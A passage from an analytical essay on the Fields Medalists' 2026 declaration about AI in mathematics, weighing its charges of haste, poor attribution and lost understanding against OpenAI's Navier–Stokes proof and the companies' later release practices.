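Journalists disagreed from the start about what caused the declaration. The Spanish news agency EFE's report of September 11, *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (ABC Color, 2026), opened with the general advance of models that solve research problems at unprecedented speed. Manach (2026), in *L’IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens*, wrote of a whole series of "resolutions". Howlett wrote that the declaration closed perhaps the most consequential week in the history of mathematics. Torres called Buckmaster's statement and the declaration "the same argument at different levels of abstraction".

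Torres's comparison is only partly right. Buckmaster complained about how one company treated two people, while most of the declaration would still apply if OpenAI had behaved perfectly and credited everyone. They overlap in the declaration's few lines on attribution. The Paper's chain of events wrongly puts the declaration before OpenAI's withdrawal from the Caltech event. OpenAI withdrew a day before the declaration, so the declaration did not cause the withdrawal.

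Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, gave a rival account of the declaration's origin, calling it a result of the Leiden Declaration. The two declarations have much in common, and Tao said that the medalists were inviting further signatures as the Leiden group had done, but he traced the text itself to discussions among the medalists. The medalists' text also does not match the rumour Harris had heard in August, of a second declaration "much more critical of AI" than the first. Its view of AI is milder than that, and the pledges of the Association for Human Mathematics fit the rumour better.

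The response suggests how much the timing mattered. The Leiden Declaration had a little over 2,100 signatures after nine days. The Fields Medalists' declaration had more than 7,000 within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Famous names and three more months of AI results must each account for part of the difference, but many people also came to the text straight from the news about OpenAI. In the Korean report, Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, responded to the declaration with a garbled version of the Buckmaster story, in which OpenAI picked up a rumour at a conference.

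OpenAI's announcement therefore explains little of the declaration's content, but probably much of its timing. Without the announcement, some of the medalists would very likely have made a similar statement eventually, perhaps after months of consultation and with actual demands. It is harder to tell whether they were reacting to the proof, to Buckmaster's account of the calls, or to the rumours of the week before, because their public statements fit all of these. The dates of their first message to each other and their first draft would narrow it down.

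## Whether the Navier–Stokes case bears out the declaration's charges

The medalists named no company or theorem, so their charges could be fair in general and still fit the Navier–Stokes case poorly. According to Proofs and Prompts, the declaration's website listed more than 7,200 signatories by September 16, about 1,400 a day since publication. That count doesn't show which of the declaration's nine paragraphs the signatories agreed with.

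Senior mathematicians were divided. On September 15, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a conference where prizewinners meet young researchers, held a panel on AI. Live Science named the panellists as Peter Scholze, Michael Harris, Geordie Williamson and Jacob Tsimerman, with Tony Feng as moderator. Scholze had signed the medalists' declaration, Tsimerman had not, and Harris had helped draft the one from Leiden.

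Most critics accepted in writing that mathematicians want understanding. They disagreed about whether machines that solve problems threaten that understanding, and about who should protect it.

### Problems as benchmarks

OpenAI did use Navier–Stokes as a benchmark, for reasons unrelated to fluids. It started because of a rumour that someone else had succeeded, tried its new model on all six open Millennium problems at once, and said it publicized the result to show how fast AI was progressing.

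Whether this harms mathematics is harder to say. Henry Cohn of MIT argued that it can in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), an essay that Tao published on his blog on September 15. In software, programmers take on "technical debt" when they ship code that works but is so messy that someone will have to sort it out later. Cohn's central claim is that answers are of limited use to people who don't understand them, because they can't tell which question to ask next. He also argued that a discovery needs an enormous collective effort before other people can use it. He gave the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Even if it is valid, it has had little impact, because other mathematicians have not managed to understand it fully.

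Cohn wrote that AI solutions are often "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated", even when they are correct and contain important new ideas. He was not complaining that someone else had solved a problem first. He had tried for years to solve the problem that Maryna Viazovska won her Fields Medal for solving, and he called her solution a net win for everyone, himself included, because it opened up work he could join.

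OpenAI's proof is better than Cohn's general description suggests. It did leave work for others, since Lei and Ren needed more than 280 pages to explain it. But they found a few clear ideas in its design, which they could keep while simplifying the rest. Claude's first write-up of the Boussinesq result, which Alpöge and Buckmaster called the worst in the history of mathematics, fits Cohn's description much better.

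Timothy Gowers objected to the medalists' premise. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he described a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value concepts because they help, to those who mainly want the concepts, and value problems because they lead to them. Gowers is nearer the first group, and he named Tsimerman as someone with a very similar attitude. He worried that the letter's message to people like him was that their temperament was wrong. He also disclosed that he has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, but that the company has never paid him.

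Gowers is probably right that the medalists described their profession too narrowly. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, also saw no consensus among mathematicians about their goals. But this doesn't help OpenAI much, because people who love solving problems lose the most when a machine solves them first, whereas someone who wants to know why a fluid blows up at least gets a proof to study. Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis.

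He also told a story in the medalists' favour. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that two positive cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, which differ by 12, 18 and 24, which each differ by 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n! in the same way. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand the subject much better when he met it later in school.

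The story also weakens the medalists' case, because an existing proof does little harm to a learner who doesn't have to be first. Euler had settled the question about cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that and learned just as much as if it had been open.

Martínez-Zoroa introduced his cascade method in his 2021 dissertation, and a doctoral student has to be the first to obtain a result. If a company had released a 166-page proof of forced blowup in 2020, a student would have had much less reason to spend years on such methods, and the ideas might have come later or not at all. His work is the closest example in the case of the "fertile ground" the medalists feared for.

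András Juhász of Oxford disagreed with that kind of argument. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he wrote that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but not unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. He admitted that he feared for his own job, but thought that many recent statements confused such fears with the purpose of research. Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation counts partly against his view, because people acquire the ability he wants to preserve by working on unsolved problems. That is a reason to leave some problems to students, but few supervisors would give a student a Millennium problem.

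Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in Proofs and Prompts that the meaning of "understanding" changes over time. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen compared famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which took enormous effort until satellite navigation made it easy, and nobody regrets the convenience.

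The comparison works when people want the answer itself, as sailors wanted to know where they were. Hardly anyone needs to know that a specially designed force can make an idealized fluid infinitely fast, so the value of OpenAI's theorem lies mostly in how the blowup happens. The classification of finite simple groups is a better example for Nguyen, but every part of that proof had an author who understood it, while on September 8 there may have been nobody who understood all of OpenAI's. Nguyen expected that it might take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret such proofs, and a small group formed within weeks to interpret the Navier–Stokes proof.

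M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, agreed with the medalists about understanding but was still "completely dissatisfied" with their text. He argued that universities and journals have rewarded people for producing results for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it. The Navier–Stokes problem illustrates his point. The Clay Mathematics Institute, not an AI company, offered $1 million for solving it, and mathematicians had treated the Millennium list as a measure of greatness for 26 years. Litt made a related point by imagining a computer that lists theorems forever by applying rules to axioms. Nobody would think it had achieved the goal of mathematics. Proving theorems was a convenient stand-in for what mathematicians value as long as only people could do it.

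### Haste

OpenAI announced its proof three days after the agents found it. The company had a full paper ready, but its announcement did not mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, though naming them would have taken only one sentence.

The rush did more visible damage to the rival papers, which Buckmaster and Alpöge released after a night's work instead of the weeks they had wanted. Buckmaster apologized for the presentation, which is evidence that the race made human work worse too. Their more readable November paper on the unforced Euler equations suggests what they could do with more time.

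The rumour explains why OpenAI launched its agents on September 1, but not why it published on September 8. By its own account, it learned on September 6 that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes, so it knew of nobody about to beat it to a Navier–Stokes proof. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI suggested that the pair post their result first and that OpenAI follow a day later. The pair chose to give up time to polish their papers if OpenAI would have waited weeks for them. But if it wanted to publish within days, they had to either post rough papers at once or post polished ones after a much bigger result had appeared. OpenAI more likely wanted to publish within days, since it had asked on September 6 for a meeting "at any point today".

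OpenAI can fairly reply that once the Lean check was complete, a long silence would have left other groups working on a solved problem. That is a good reason to announce that a proof exists, but a weaker one to publish everything within two days, since a month's wait would have made little difference to a question that Leray left open in 1934. Only OpenAI could have removed the pressure on the pair, by promising to hold its result until they were ready. OpenAI is therefore mostly responsible for the pace, although the pair's decision to publish first on Monday night meant that it had an accusation to answer on Tuesday.

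### Attribution and plagiarism

Part of the attribution charge rests on public facts. OpenAI omitted Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, named no author, and conceded that it could not rule out an influence through training. Nobody has shown that the model learned from Buckmaster's and Alpöge's drafts, that OpenAI's staff knew their method, or that the proof copies their work. The medalists wrote only that rushed announcements raise plagiarism questions. This one did, but plagiarism remains an allegation.

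OpenAI's choice of author is defensible. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* in November, Gowers wrote after the unit distance result in May that the model had used highly non-trivial human mathematics but that no human should be credited with the solution. If OpenAI's staff contributed no mathematical idea to the Navier–Stokes proof, putting their names on it as its discoverers would be misleading.

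But David Holmes, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta's columnist that besides taking credit, authors take responsibility for a text, can answer questions about it, and would be embarrassed by a mistake. No named person has accepted that role for the Navier–Stokes paper. When Quanta asked about another paper signed "OpenAI", a spokesperson replied that it was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". That could explain who deserves credit, but it doesn't tell a reader whom to ask about the uniqueness lemma. The company could have named the people responsible for the paper without calling them its discoverers.

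### Whether people took up the proof

The medalists feared that AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them, and that mathematicians would stop passing on what they know. In the Navier–Stokes case, mathematicians took up the work at once. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol posted a theorem about flows of this type nine days after the announcement. Lei and Ren explained the whole construction and, by day 80, had simplified it. The case is evidence against this charge, or at least against the idea that an AI's proof of a famous theorem must stay unread.

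Lei and Ren did the work of going through an AI's solution and polishing it, although there were reasons to expect that mathematicians might not. In April, Bessis (2026) recalled in *The fall of the theorem economy* that he never wrote down his best theorem. He had already left academia when he announced it in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that some young mathematician would work it out. He later decided that this had been "stupid", because claiming the result had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. Cohn also thought that going through AI's messy solutions is unpleasant partly because mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery, though he expected these norms to change, perhaps quickly.

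Lei and Ren had two advantages that Bessis's imagined reader lacked. OpenAI had published a complete argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and the problem was so famous that explaining its solution would bring attention. Most theorems are not famous enough for that. If Lei and Ren both worked full time for eleven weeks, explaining a hundred proofs of similar difficulty at the same rate would take one person about 42 years. Most AI-written papers are presumably easier, but few would attract two specialists for a week.

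Even fame may not be enough if there is nothing readable to start from. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, came out on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Alpöge had tried to produce a version for people to read, but it ran past 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted by Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. At 20 pages a day, it would take 34 years to read, compared with under nine days for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

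Mathematicians also share unfinished ideas in conversation, and here the case supports the medalists more clearly. Сизов reported that some mathematicians had begun to wonder whether their own Codex sessions had fed into OpenAI's models, and warned that a laboratory that sees a promising route can now spend tens of millions of dollars to overtake the people who found it. That gives researchers a reason to keep quiet, as Chu had feared in August. Buckmaster had already been careful not to name his problem or his method in his first email to OpenAI. Mathematicians who have followed his story may well share less with one another.

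In an August talk at an OpenAI summit, *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), Litt had described how progress in mathematics could stall even if AI became far better at it than people, as results pile up and academic institutions fail to adapt. Bubeck had asked him to imagine a future worth avoiding. In his September essay, Litt called such a stall plausibly the default outcome, though he expected mathematicians to avoid it. He argued that if people value understanding, an explosion of new mathematics will create more work for mathematicians than ever.

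### Who decides how this turns out

The medalists ended by placing much of the responsibility on "the humans in control of this new technology". The economist Tyler Cowen replied the next day that they had given no argument for this. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) thought more would depend on how well mathematicians adapt. He argued that if explaining what an AI has proved is as important as the medalists say, the profession can reward the people who do it with jobs, pay and status. He also expected funding for mathematics to rise, and thought someone might well build AI systems that teach understanding. He found the complaint "oddly early", which is unfair to people who had been raising most of it since the spring.

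Litt reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thought the basic problem was the technology rather than the laboratories' conduct, ethical or not, so mathematicians needed a plan that would work even if AI kept improving. He wrote that it is absurd to expect academic institutions to survive unchanged when existing systems can produce fairly good results for a few dollars each.

The Navier–Stokes case supports Litt on whether AI would solve the problem, and the medalists on how it was solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge already had a result for the forced Euler equations, Tao thought on September 7 that their method would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes, and by November 20 they had a blowup without any force. AI would therefore probably have helped settle the problem within months even if OpenAI had ignored the rumour. But OpenAI's executives decided when to publish, whom to credit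 and which records to release, and those decisions caused most of the harm that can be documented.

They also affect how mathematicians can respond. Cowen's proposal works well for Lei and Ren, whom a hiring committee could reward now. But they could do their work only because OpenAI released a paper that a person can read. The work Cowen wants to reward is much harder when a company publishes only code.

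Mathematicians have begun to use their power. Quanta Magazine reported that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and that a new preprint server, Hexagon, requires contributors to disclose how much of their own paper they understand. In a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman objected to the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it makes mathematicians spectators. He said they should ask what they want to happen, and keep deciding for themselves which mathematics is interesting.

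### What the companies did afterwards

OpenAI does not appear to have responded to the declaration by name. On October 6, less than four weeks after the medalists warned about "mass production", the company released hundreds of papers at once, all signed "OpenAI". The medalists had asked companies to reconsider this kind of release, and this one was larger than any before it.

OpenAI handled its next release differently. On October 26 it announced three results. One concerned the Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain computer problems must take to solve. The third established that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI) says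 that feedback from academics led the company to change how it releases results. The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand the manuscripts, and the experts recommended a different release strategy for each field.

OpenAI also wrote that the manuscripts were best seen as "a form of raw research data" that people still had to turn into understanding. This is close to what the medalists had argued, and it is the closest the company has come to replying. The position is also convenient for OpenAI, because turning the manuscripts into understanding takes the most work and the company leaves it to others. The Caltech mathematicians had complained in September that companies expect such work without pay or credit, and the byline on all three papers was still "OpenAI". Whether the new arrangement is an improvement depends largely on what the shepherds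 and their groups get for their work.

In November OpenAI started a science blog. OpenAI's *Our new blog for science* says researchers would use it to explain how to check AI's work and where a method falls short. A day after starting the blog, the company offered free ChatGPT access to up to 200,000 researchers. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* states that by default the company does not train its models on data shared through the program. For people who join, this policy removes much of the uncertainty about training that Thom and Buckmaster had complained of, but it does not settle what happened to the two men's own sessions.

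Other companies followed no common standard. Google DeepMind kept to the traditional one in October, when dozens of its researchers and their academic co-authors signed a paper in *Science*. Anthropic has listed Claude as the author of a paper. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge at least put his own name to the announcement, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several Lean checkers within a day. But the release was a much worse explanation than OpenAI's in September. The accompanying note sketched the argument in terms that made no sense to specialists, one of whom told Quanta Magazine that only the Lean files gave a reason to take it seriously.

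Alpöge may also have felt some pressure to hurry, since OpenAI had published work on a weaker form of the hypothesis in October. But he had seen in September how a rushed release harms a paper, and this time he published without any readable proof. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) accused AI companies of putting technical validity ahead of accountability, clarity and understanding. It also said that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but the independent checks have made that a weak objection. It further complained that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof, and that day this was true of Alpöge as well.
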